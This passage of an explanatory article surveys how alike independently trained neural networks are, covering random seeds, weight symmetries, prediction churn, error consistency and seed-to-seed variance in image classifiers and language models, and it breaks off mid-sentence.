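# How functionally similar independently trained neural networks turn out to be

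## What independent training changes, and what it means for two networks to be the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A developer starts the weights at random values, then runs an automatic procedure, called training, that changes them little by little until the function fits a set of examples. Because the starting values are random, and training usually draws more random numbers along the way, two networks trained on the same examples end up with different weights. They usually score about the same on a test, but it is harder to determine whether they are alike in other ways.

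Averaging several networks into an ensemble helps only where the members differ. A researcher who trains one network and describes its behaviour assumes that a second training run would have produced much the same behaviour. A regulator checking how a developer trained a model needs to know which of the model's traits come from the declared method and which come from chance.

### Weights, function and loss

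Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build a network up from a single unit, or neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with a further constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

unit(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units that read the same inputs form a layer. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer: a score for each category in an image classifier, or for each possible next word or word fragment in a language model. The number, width and arrangement of the layers make up the architecture. ("Weights" usually covers the biases too.)

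A network's architecture and weights completely determine the function it computes, but Petersen and Zech remark that a given function can typically be produced by more than one set of weights, and even by more than one architecture. Much of the difficulty in comparing networks comes from this.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the network's answer is far from the right one. To reduce the average loss over the training examples, a program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

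The order of training examples can change the weights a network ends up with, even in a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx. Suppose the weight starts at w = 0.5 and the loss is the squared error. The first example has input 2 and right answer 2. The network outputs 1, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9, and the loss on that example drops to 0.04. A second example, with input 1 and right answer 2, then raises the weight to 1.12. If the second example had come first, the weight would have ended at 0.96. Large networks train on small batches of examples in turn, so the same dependence on order arises at every step, across millions or billions of weights. There is also no single lowest point of the loss to which all these paths would lead. Petersen and Zech stress that the loss of a deep network is typically not convex, so gradient descent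 has no general guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

### What can differ between two trainings

A run is one training of a network from start to finish. Its recipe is everything the developer chooses except the random numbers, including the data, the architecture and size, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and its settings. A complete recipe is long. For example, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of training that include dataset versions, training scripts, software libraries, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the type of chip.

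The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. That sequence determines the initialization (the weights before training) and the data order. Depending on the recipe, it may also determine dropout (switching off random units during training) or random alterations of the training images. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of 45 new language-model runs with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, the seed sets the initialization and data order. Even with a fixed seed, a little randomness can remain, because a computer's sum of many decimals depends slightly on the order of the additions, and parallel hardware can vary that order.

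A new seed can change the data order and other random choices in training as well as the initialization. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied these sources of randomness one at a time in an image generator and measured how much an image-quality score spread from run to run. The standard deviation was 0.294 when only the initialization varied, 0.221 when only the data order varied, and 0.336 when only the random noise that this kind of model adds to its training images varied. With everything varying, it was 0.438. Three independent contributions of those sizes would combine to about 0.50, so their effects overlap, and any one source alone produces much of the spread. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite earlier work by Summers and Dinneen to the same effect. That work, which *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) also describes, found that changing one bit of the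 initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. Training evidently amplifies small differences, and their source seems to matter rather little.

Language models add a complication because developers train them in stages. The main training on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests. Two chat models may share a base model and differ only in post-training, which makes them much less independent than two models that started from separate random weights.

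### Why the weights cannot be compared number by number

With two finished networks of the same architecture, the obvious thing to do is to line up their weights and subtract. A network with one input, two ReLU units and one output is enough to show why this fails. Let the input weights be (1, −1) and the output weights (1, −1), with no biases. The network then computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

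For an input of 3, the first unit produces 3, the second produces 0, and the output is 3. For an input of −2, the first produces 0, the second produces 2, and the output is −2.

Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (−1, 1). The sum is then −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is still x. All four weights have changed sign, but the function is the same. Averaging the weights of the two versions, however, gives a network whose weights are all zero and which outputs zero for every input. The distance between weights is just as misleading about whether two networks compute the same function. If the four weights are treated as coordinates, the two working versions are 4 apart, while the all-zero network is only 2 from each.

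Reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and write it out for a layer of any width. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, the layer's weights W become PW, its biases b become Pb, and the next layer's weights V become VPᵀ. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so the layer outputs the same values in a new order, and the Pᵀ in the next layer's weights undoes the reordering.

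A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the counts multiply across layers, so three layers of 512 units give about 10^3498 equivalent sets of weights. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at 10^55109, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the seed determines which of these sets a training run reaches.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues changes besides reordering that leave a network's function the same. With ReLU units, you can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the small network, input weights (2, −1) with output weights (½, −1) still give f(x) = x. In the attention layers of language models, which combine information from different positions in a text, a whole family of matrix transformations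 also leaves the function unchanged.

Averaging also damages networks of realistic size. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports that a plain average of two independently trained networks generally loses much of its accuracy. Reordering one network's units first can in some cases bring the pair close to linear mode connectivity, where error barely rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The toy example is limited because its two versions compute exactly the same function by construction. Two real runs need not be reorderings of each other, and a large difference in their weights is no evidence either way.

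This is an obstacle for auditors. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a hash, the short code that identifies a file of weights, doesn't show how the developer produced them, and a developer could change the hash just by shuffling units. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) argues that repeating the whole training and comparing the result wouldn't work either, because hardware noise prevents an exact match and the retraining would be enormously expensive. It proposes that the auditor retrain a few short segments between saved checkpoints and tolerate small deviations. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) goes further and has the trainer log a compact record of every update, so that a program can replay a random sample of the updates. Liu and Sharma tested this on language models of 100 million to 2 billion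 parameters. Both methods check the history of a single run, so they don't show how alike two honest runs of the same recipe are.

### Six senses of "the same"

If weights are no guide, the comparison has to rest on what the networks do with inputs. Researchers have meant at least six things by sameness, here in roughly rising order of demand:

1. Equal score: the two networks get the same share of a test right, or have the same average loss.
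2. Equal predictions: they give the same answer to each input. The share of inputs on which their answers differ is their churn.
3. Equal probabilities: they assign the same probability to every possible answer. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. Matching internals: their layers produce corresponding representations, a representation being the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input.
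5. Exchangeable parts: the early layers of one network work when joined to the late layers of the other, usually through a small connecting layer.
6. Equal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs: the agreement persists out-of-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

The swapped two-unit network passes all six tests if the comparison of internals ignores the order of units. Real pairs of networks pass each test only to some degree, and passing one does not imply passing the next.

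Independently trained networks often get nearly equal scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of language tasks for three runs that differ in initialization and data order. But the same runs differ by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar, so even equality of scores, the weakest kind of sameness, depends on the choice of test. Scores also differ between runs often enough to change published rankings. Coakley and Gundersen describe two systems for finding names in text, with reported scores of 90.94 and 91.21 per cent. When Reimers and Gurevych reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better.

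A score also doesn't show which inputs a network gets right. Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 images right may fail on the same 100 images or on entirely different ones. Their churn, the share of images on which their predictions differ, can therefore be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent.

Two networks can make the same prediction while assigning very different probabilities. One may give "cat" 51 per cent and "dog" 49, while the other gives them 99 and 1, and both answer "cat". The difference matters a good deal for language models, which generate text by sampling from these probabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that training runs agree more closely on frequent words than on rare ones. It also found that after diverging during training, runs of larger models converge again but runs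 of small models do not.

Ensembles also give indirect evidence that runs of one recipe produce different networks. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models that were identical except for the seed and averaged their raw output scores. As they added members of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34. The estimated limit for enlarging a single network was 3.43, and an ensemble of three members already had a lower loss than that. Averaging identical outputs would change nothing, so the whole benefit of adding members must come from differences between runs. Changing only the data order or only the initialization produced most of the gain.

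What happens between input and output is a further matter. Consider a second small network, with one ReLU unit and a bias:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1

For every x ≥ −1, this equals x, as in the two-unit network, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two networks if all the test inputs lie between −1 and 1. Their hidden layers still differ: at x = 0.5, the first network's holds the pair (0.5, 0) and the second's holds the single number 1.5, and no reordering turns one into the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state the general rule that functionally similar models may use dissimilar representations. Clear disagreement between outputs is more informative about representations, which must then differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the whole disagreement.

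Networks with matching internals may not have exchangeable parts, because any measure of how similar representations are must ignore some differences (at least the order of units) and may ignore one that later layers depend on. Networks with different internals can also have exchangeable parts, which is why the order of the list is only rough. The two toy networks have different internals, but a connecting layer can join them. It subtracts the first network's second hidden number from its first hidden number and adds 1, and the other network's output layer then gives the right answer.

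Ordinary test data cannot show whether two networks agree on unfamiliar inputs. The two-unit and one-unit networks agree perfectly on everything between −1 and 1, but at x = −5 the two-unit network outputs −5 and the one-unit network outputs −1. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement between real classifiers may likewise only reflect inputs that were easy to classify, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify the differences.

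## Choosing the runs to compare and the reference points

All six kinds of sameness are relations between two particular networks, so researchers have to choose which two to compare. If two image classifiers disagree on a tenth of their test images, the cause could be the initialization, the data order, a difference in the training recipe, or hardware rounding. Researchers can't identify the cause from a single pair, but they often can from a planned set of runs.

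### Changing one thing at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of randomness its own seed. To isolate one source, they trained 100 networks, each with a different value for that source's seed, and kept the other seeds constant. Varying only the initialization seed shows the effect of initialization, and varying only the shuffling seed shows the effect of data order. Varying all the seeds together shows whether the effects add up.

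Comparing runs from different training recipes takes more care, because runs also differ by chance. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, a single trained network, from the procedure that produced it. A claim about a procedure needs several runs. When the change can be applied to an existing network, as an extra round of training can, they recommend a paired design, which compares each run before and after the change. Suppose three runs score 70, 72 and 74 before the change, and 71, 73 and 75 after it. If the two groups were unrelated runs, the 4-point spread within each group would hide the 1-point gain. The paired comparison shows a 1-point gain for every run.

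Runs can't be paired when the architecture changes, because the altered networks can't start from the old ones. Sellam and colleagues then treat the two groups as independent, which usually widens the margin of error. To estimate that margin, they repeatedly draw runs and test examples at random, allowing repeats, and record how much the average score varies. With three runs and 10,000 test examples, most of the uncertainty may come from the small number of runs.

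### Why a fixed seed does not fix the run

A random seed does not control the small rounding differences that parallel hardware introduces. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, cuDNN, a widely used library for graphics processors, changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 per cent. Users can switch this variation off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15 per cent.

A change this small matters as much as a new initialization. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet, a small image classifier, to about 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

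| What varied between runs | Churn (%) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| Data order | 10.6 | 0.25 |
| Random alterations of the images | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| cuDNN only | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| All of these | 10.7 | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6 | 0.21 |

For the last row, they changed one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of networks, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both networks finished near 90 per cent.

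Every source of randomness changes some weight slightly, which is enough to set off the same divergence. The runs in the first row share their data order and those in the second share their initialization, yet neither group agrees noticeably more than runs that share only the recipe. Because the contributions aren't additive, a one-factor experiment can't attribute half of the churn to initialization and half to data order.

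This sensitivity has limits. Networks without a hidden layer made identical predictions after a one-bit change, although adding a single hidden layer made the predictions differ again. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the one-bit change produced churn of 0.30 per cent, compared with 0.56 per cent when everything varied.

Language models also diverge when a developer repeats a whole run. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, retrained the 160-million-parameter language model Pythia-160M with its original seed and training software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. They measured similarity by how strongly one model passes an implanted preference on to another. By that measure, the copy was only about as close to the original as a model with the same initialization but a different data order. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026),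 in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that same-seed reruns of a larger model were only slightly more alike in what they refuse than runs from different seeds.

Tang and colleagues did a second rerun with the same nominal settings but a newer version of the software. They later discovered that the new version lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a different schedule, reaching the minimum at step 143,000 instead of around step 115,000. This unintended change made the cumulative learning rate about 6 per cent higher.

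### Disturbing one copy of a network

Two runs are certain to share a history only if one starts as a copy of the other's saved weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, built an experiment on this:

1. Choose starting weights, either random or from an already trained network.
2. Train the network up to a chosen step.
3. Make a copy and add a small disturbance to the copy's weights.
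4. Train both to the end on the same batches, with the same image alterations and with hardware randomness switched off.
5. Measure how far apart they have ended up.

Without a disturbance, the two copies finish identical, so any difference between them must come from the disturbance. A same-seed rerun on other hardware cannot establish the source of a difference in this way.

The disturbance is either random noise across the weights or a rescaled gradient from one extra batch, which imitates one more training step. Kwok and colleagues give its size relative to the initial weights, so 0.01 means about 1 per cent of those weights' overall magnitude. Their main measure is the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights.

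In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01 per cent at initialization reliably led to a large barrier. Disturbing a single weight out of roughly a million was enough, even though that change is well below the noise from hardware. The same disturbances led to much smaller barriers when they came 0.5 per cent of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. After the halfway point, only disturbances of 10 per cent produced any barrier.

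The two copies might still be the same network with its units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with the reordering method of Ainsworth and colleagues, which didn't lower the barriers at all. They concede that a better method might. But the same method somewhat lowers barriers between networks that start from different random weights, so its failure here suggests that the copies compute different functions. The copies' internal representations had also diverged.

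Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, introduced randomness only then, and still saw nearly the full spread in accuracy. This seems to contradict the finding that sensitivity fades so early, but their randomness continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. The studies also used different measures, and a run may be stable by one and unstable by the other, because two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual images.

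Two runs that start from the same trained network can have no measurable barrier between them and still end with weights that are far apart. Kwok and colleagues took a larger ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1 per cent left no measurable barrier, but the final distance between the two sets of weights was about 39 after a disturbance of 0.001 per cent and about 40 after one of 1 per cent. Results for language models were less predictable. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers after further training, so two post-trained models can lose their linear connection even though they share a base model.

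A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the barriers caused by disturbances at initialization. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because *The Butterfly Effect* gives opposite directions for both effects in its main text and appendix.

### Public collections of repeated runs

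Training a language model many times is expensive, so researchers often use collections of runs that others have released. The MultiBERTs are 25 runs of BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, and five of them come with 28 checkpoints each from earlier in training. The original BERT scores within their range on most tasks, but it beats all 25 at detecting duplicate questions and does worse than all of them on a reading test. Slight differences in the training setup, as well as chance, may have affected its scores.

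*PolyPythias* covers models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size (counting the original Pythia run) and 154 checkpoints per run. The software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so changing the seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order, even though the underlying text is the same.

*DataDecide* (2025) varies the training data instead. For each of 25 text datasets, it contains models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with more than 30,000 checkpoints in total. It has three runs per dataset at the largest model size, according to Chang and colleagues.

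In all three collections, the standard seed changes both initialization and data order, so comparing runs shows how much they differ but can't separate the two causes. The largest models in these collections have a billion parameters. *PolyPythias* cites ten models with 7 billion parameters by Madaan and colleagues, but their checkpoints were not public. According to Chang and colleagues, each of those runs took about 15,000 processor-hours.

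The PolyPythias runs were largely stable. At a given size, accuracy was similar across seeds, and the main phases of training came at similar steps. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25 per cent, a score of 0.5 would mean that the networks gave the same answer on 62.5 per cent of questions.

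Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. They were the only runs with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the only ones with sudden jumps in training loss. A researcher who had trained only seeds 0, 1 and 2 would not have seen the problem. The two-standard-deviation cutoff is crude with ten runs per size, but a separate analysis of weight statistics identified the same two runs. It also showed that they left the usual course long before their accuracy fell. The analysis was of little use as an early warning, because a reliable forecast of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

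At 160 million parameters, the release also includes runs meant to separate the two causes. Three "weight-seed" models were supposed to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in initialization, and three "data-seed" models only in data order. Tang and colleagues examined the saved checkpoints and found that the weight-seed models had not trained from a different initialization. Their random weights at step 0 were as far from the original's as independent draws should be, but something had overwritten them by step 1, when they matched the original's exactly.

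Tang and colleagues confirmed this from the padding rows in the model's table of word vectors. No training text uses these rows, so they only shrink during training. In the finished models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

The weight-seed models therefore share both initialization and data order with the original. The remaining difference seems to come from the optimizer, which keeps a running average of past gradients and still held an average computed from the discarded weights. By the end of training, that leftover average, together with any hardware noise, had put these models about as far from the original as the data-seed models were. The mistake was in effect an accidental version of the disturbance experiment in a language model.

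Any study that used the weight-seed models as examples of different initializations has to be redone, and Tang and colleagues trained replacement models for their own study. They also found that, contrary to the release, the data-seed models don't use the same data orders as the main runs with the same numbers. But the initializations of the main runs they checked were correct, so the stability results above are unaffected.

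### A ceiling and a floor

Even with well-chosen runs, a similarity score of 0.80 means little by itself. If the same measure gives 0.95 for one model measured twice and 0.75 for two unrelated models, then 0.80 is only a quarter of the way from the unrelated models' score to 0.95, but it would be four fifths of the way if the unrelated models scored 0.20.

Two runs can't be expected to agree more often than one model agrees with itself, so that rate is the ceiling. It is 100% for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, but lower for a language model that samples its answers, because the model can respond differently each time.

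The floor is harder to set, because unrelated models may agree just by being good at the same task. If two classifiers each label 90 per cent of images correctly across ten categories, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they agree on about 81 per cent of images, a churn of about 19 per cent. Summers and Dinneen measured a churn of 10.7 per cent, well below this, so their runs share many mistakes, perhaps because some images are hard for any network.

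Subtracting chance agreement doesn't always give a good floor either. In *PolyPythias*, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy had only begun to improve, and then fell to 0.5. The suggested explanation is that all the runs start by choosing the same wrong answers. A better floor for trained models is the agreement between pairs of trained models that share everything except the factor being tested. For example, Chang and colleagues measured the effect of shared training text by comparing pairs of runs on the same text with pairs of runs on different texts.

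### Correcting for noisy measurement

Estimating each score from a few sampled answers adds noise, which lowers the correlation between two models even if their underlying behaviour is identical. Suppose a model's measured refusal rate on each prompt is its true rate plus random error. If the errors are independent between models, they leave the covariance of the two sets of rates unchanged on average but increase both variances, so the correlation falls.

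Spearman's correction, from 1904, reverses the effect. If r is the measured correlation and ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements, then

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ × ρᵦ)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from true differences between prompts. For reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.96, the correction divides a measured correlation of 0.78 by √(0.95 × 0.96), or about 0.955, which gives about 0.82. Two sets of measurements of the same model have an expected correlation equal to their reliability, so the correction raises the ceiling to 1.

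To estimate reliability, Chang and colleagues took 20 answers per prompt, split them into odd- and even-numbered halves, and calculated the correlation h between the two sets of rates. Each half is noisier than the full set because it has only ten answers, so they adjusted h with the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability as ρ = 2h / (1 + h). If h is 0.905, the reliability is 0.95.

The correction assumes that the two models' measurement errors are independent. If an automatic judge misreads the same kind of answer from both models, the shared mistake raises the measured correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further. When the reliabilities are low, the corrected value is very uncertain and can even exceed 1. The correction also doesn't address the problems of using a small or unrepresentative set of prompts, or of having only two runs.

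## Comparing predictions on familiar data

The simplest way to compare two runs is to give both the same test inputs, drawn from the same source as the training data, and compare their answers. This requires no access to the weights. For classifiers, researchers count how often the two answers differ. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), so researchers can also compare the full sets of probabilities.

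### Churn and agreement corrected for chance

Churn is the share of test inputs on which two classifiers give different labels. It can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives similar limits for the share of inputs that both get right, which is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 1. For example, two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate may both be right on 80 to 90 per cent of inputs.

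Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 per cent of inputs. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of inputs. Now suppose a test finds exactly one right on only 8 per cent. Because their accuracies are equal, each classifier is the only one wrong on 4 per cent of inputs. Each is wrong on 10 per cent in total, so both are wrong on the remaining 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

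Cohen's kappa, applied here to whether each answer is right or wrong, turns this into a score. The classifiers match in correctness on 92 per cent of inputs, and independent errors would give 82 per cent:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

This version of kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is called error consistency. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that for two equally accurate classifiers, it equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. If one copied 56 per cent of its answers, the other 44 per cent would be independent, and in 18 per cent of those, or 8 per cent of the total, one classifier would be right and the other wrong.

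Churn in this example may be higher than 8 per cent, because two wrong answers can also differ. If the classifiers choose different wrong labels on half of the inputs that both get wrong, churn is 11 per cent. Error consistency does not count those disagreements. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a variant of this measure, called CAPA, which counts them and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

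Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. For classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 70 per cent, it can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker one misses every input that the stronger one misses. If one classifier is perfect, kappa is zero whatever the other does. Runs of one recipe usually have similar accuracies, so this matters mainly for comparisons between recipes. Small test sets make kappa imprecise for comparisons both within and between recipes. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 test images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed published comparisons of image classifiers with human observers, many of the reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.

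### How much image classifiers disagree

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic measurement in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained ten networks on each of five image datasets, varying the initialization, data order and image alterations. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others. On CIFAR-10, for example, one run classifies 93.97 per cent of the images correctly, and the other gets 2.62 per cent of those wrong, or about 2.5 per cent of all images. The reverse is equally common, so exactly one run is right on 4.9 per cent of images, compared with 11.3 per cent if their errors were independent.

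| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Churn (%) | Churn where one given run is right (%) | Churn where that run is wrong (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 53.8 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 11.4 | 68.8 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 | 0.76 |
| iNaturalist | 61.0 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 54.3 | 0.76 |
| SVHN | 87.2 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 0.54 |

Churn depends on more than accuracy. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 is within 3 percentage points of their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but churn is much higher on CIFAR-100. Most disagreements involve images that a given run gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, these account for only 6 per cent of the images but more than half of the churn.

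Runs also differed substantially on a second measure, based on all the probabilities, so the churn is more than an artefact of choosing a single top answer. Many of the disagreements could in principle be near-ties, where a tiny change in probability switches the top answer. A network's margin is the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two networks can disagree on an image only if the total difference between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their margins, so confident networks need a large difference to disagree.

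In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, churn was 8.0 per cent when all sources of randomness varied, 7.9 per cent when the runs shared their data order and 5.7 per cent when they shared their initialization. With both shared, runs on ordinary processors were identical, but runs on graphics processors still had a churn of 3.7 per cent from hardware noise. These results conflict with those of Summers and Dinneen, whose runs disagreed almost equally whichever source of randomness varied. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) repeated their experiment and confirmed that a one-bit change can produce the full amount of churn, but found that this depends on the length of training. Differences in training length may explain part of the conflict.

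A developer can also reduce churn through co-distillation, in which two networks train together and are penalised for giving different probabilities. The developer then keeps one of them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated this procedure and compared the networks they kept from each run. Churn fell from 15.2 to 11.5 per cent on ImageNet and from 26.8 to 17.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet and by about 3 points on CIFAR-100. The method requires roughly twice as much training.

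### Whether some seeds are better than others

Runs that disagree on several per cent of images usually differ in accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Jordan argued that most of this difference is noise from the finite test set, based on training a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

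If some seeds produced better networks, a run that did well on one set of images should also do well on another. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the second half. Choosing the best of many runs by test score would therefore have been almost useless.

To explain this, Jordan gave each image i an error rate εᵢ, the share of runs that misclassify it. The hypothesis was that a run's errors on different images are independent, as if each run tossed a separate biased coin for every image. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs got one image right and 60.7 per cent got another right. Independence predicts that 21.97 per cent would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent. For n test images, the hypothesis predicts

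variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with a measured 0.149. The excess variance suggests that the runs would differ with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Even when errors are independent between images, two runs tend to miss the same hard images, because each image has the same probability of being classified correctly in every run. The formula also gives the expected share of images that exactly one of two runs gets right, which is 2n times the variance. Here that is 2 × 10,000 × 0.00145², or about 4.2 per cent. Hundreds of answers can therefore change between right and wrong from one run to another while overall accuracy stays nearly the same.

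Jordan traced the test-set noise to class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. For example, among images that 30 to 40 per cent of runs label "cat", 30 to 40 per cent are cats. For a two-class task, this implies that the variance of accuracy is about the error rate divided by 2n. The formula closely predicted the spread on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues had used the same property to explain why the rate at which two runs disagree is often about the same as the error rate of one run. In the table above, the two rates are close for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the churn of 15.2 per cent is far below the error rate of 24 per cent.

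Jordan also found cases where seeds do matter. After only 4 passes through the data, the estimated genuine spread was 0.52 points, almost all of the measured 0.56. The genuine spread was also larger on test images that differ systematically from the training data. The clearest case was BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT-Base. Jordan fine-tuned (trained further) a single pretrained copy of each model 1,000 times on a paraphrase-detection task. The estimated genuine standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large, so trying several seeds and keeping the best can improve BERT-Large.

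Later work on language models makes Jordan's main conclusion look less general. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initialization seed. They reported that the standard deviation between seeds is generally well below the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single model's score. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it is fairer to compare the standard deviation with one standard error. The standard deviation was smaller than the standard error on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test (0.21 points against 0.47), but larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.87 against 0.55), and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge (0.57 against 0.37).

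The last two results are informative because Jordan's coin-toss model cannot produce a spread between seeds larger than the standard error. A larger spread means a run's errors on different questions vary together. On MMLU, where the models scored about 26 per cent with four options, one possible cause is that each run tends to pick a particular answer letter. When the models instead chose the text that best completed the question, the seed spread fell to 0.22, below the standard error of 0.40. These figures are averages over checkpoints from all of training, including early ones, where real differences between seeds are more likely.

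The choice of seed can also matter when fine-tuning recent models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of a small set of added weights and the order of the training examples. The models always gave their most probable answer, so sampling added no randomness, but the variation between runs was still roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Someone comparing two fine-tuning recipes with one run each could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better recipe.

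### Comparing the probabilities of language models

Accuracy and churn use only a network's top answer. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues instead compare two-class networks by the gap between their raw scores for the two classes (*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, 2024). Their measure is based on the share of test points that must be discounted before a network's distribution of gaps matches the average distribution across runs. It can detect that one network is much more confident than another even if their accuracy and churn look unremarkable. But it compares distributions over the whole test set, so two networks could match even if their large gaps occur on different inputs.

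KL divergence compares probabilities input by input. For distributions p and q over the possible next tokens s,

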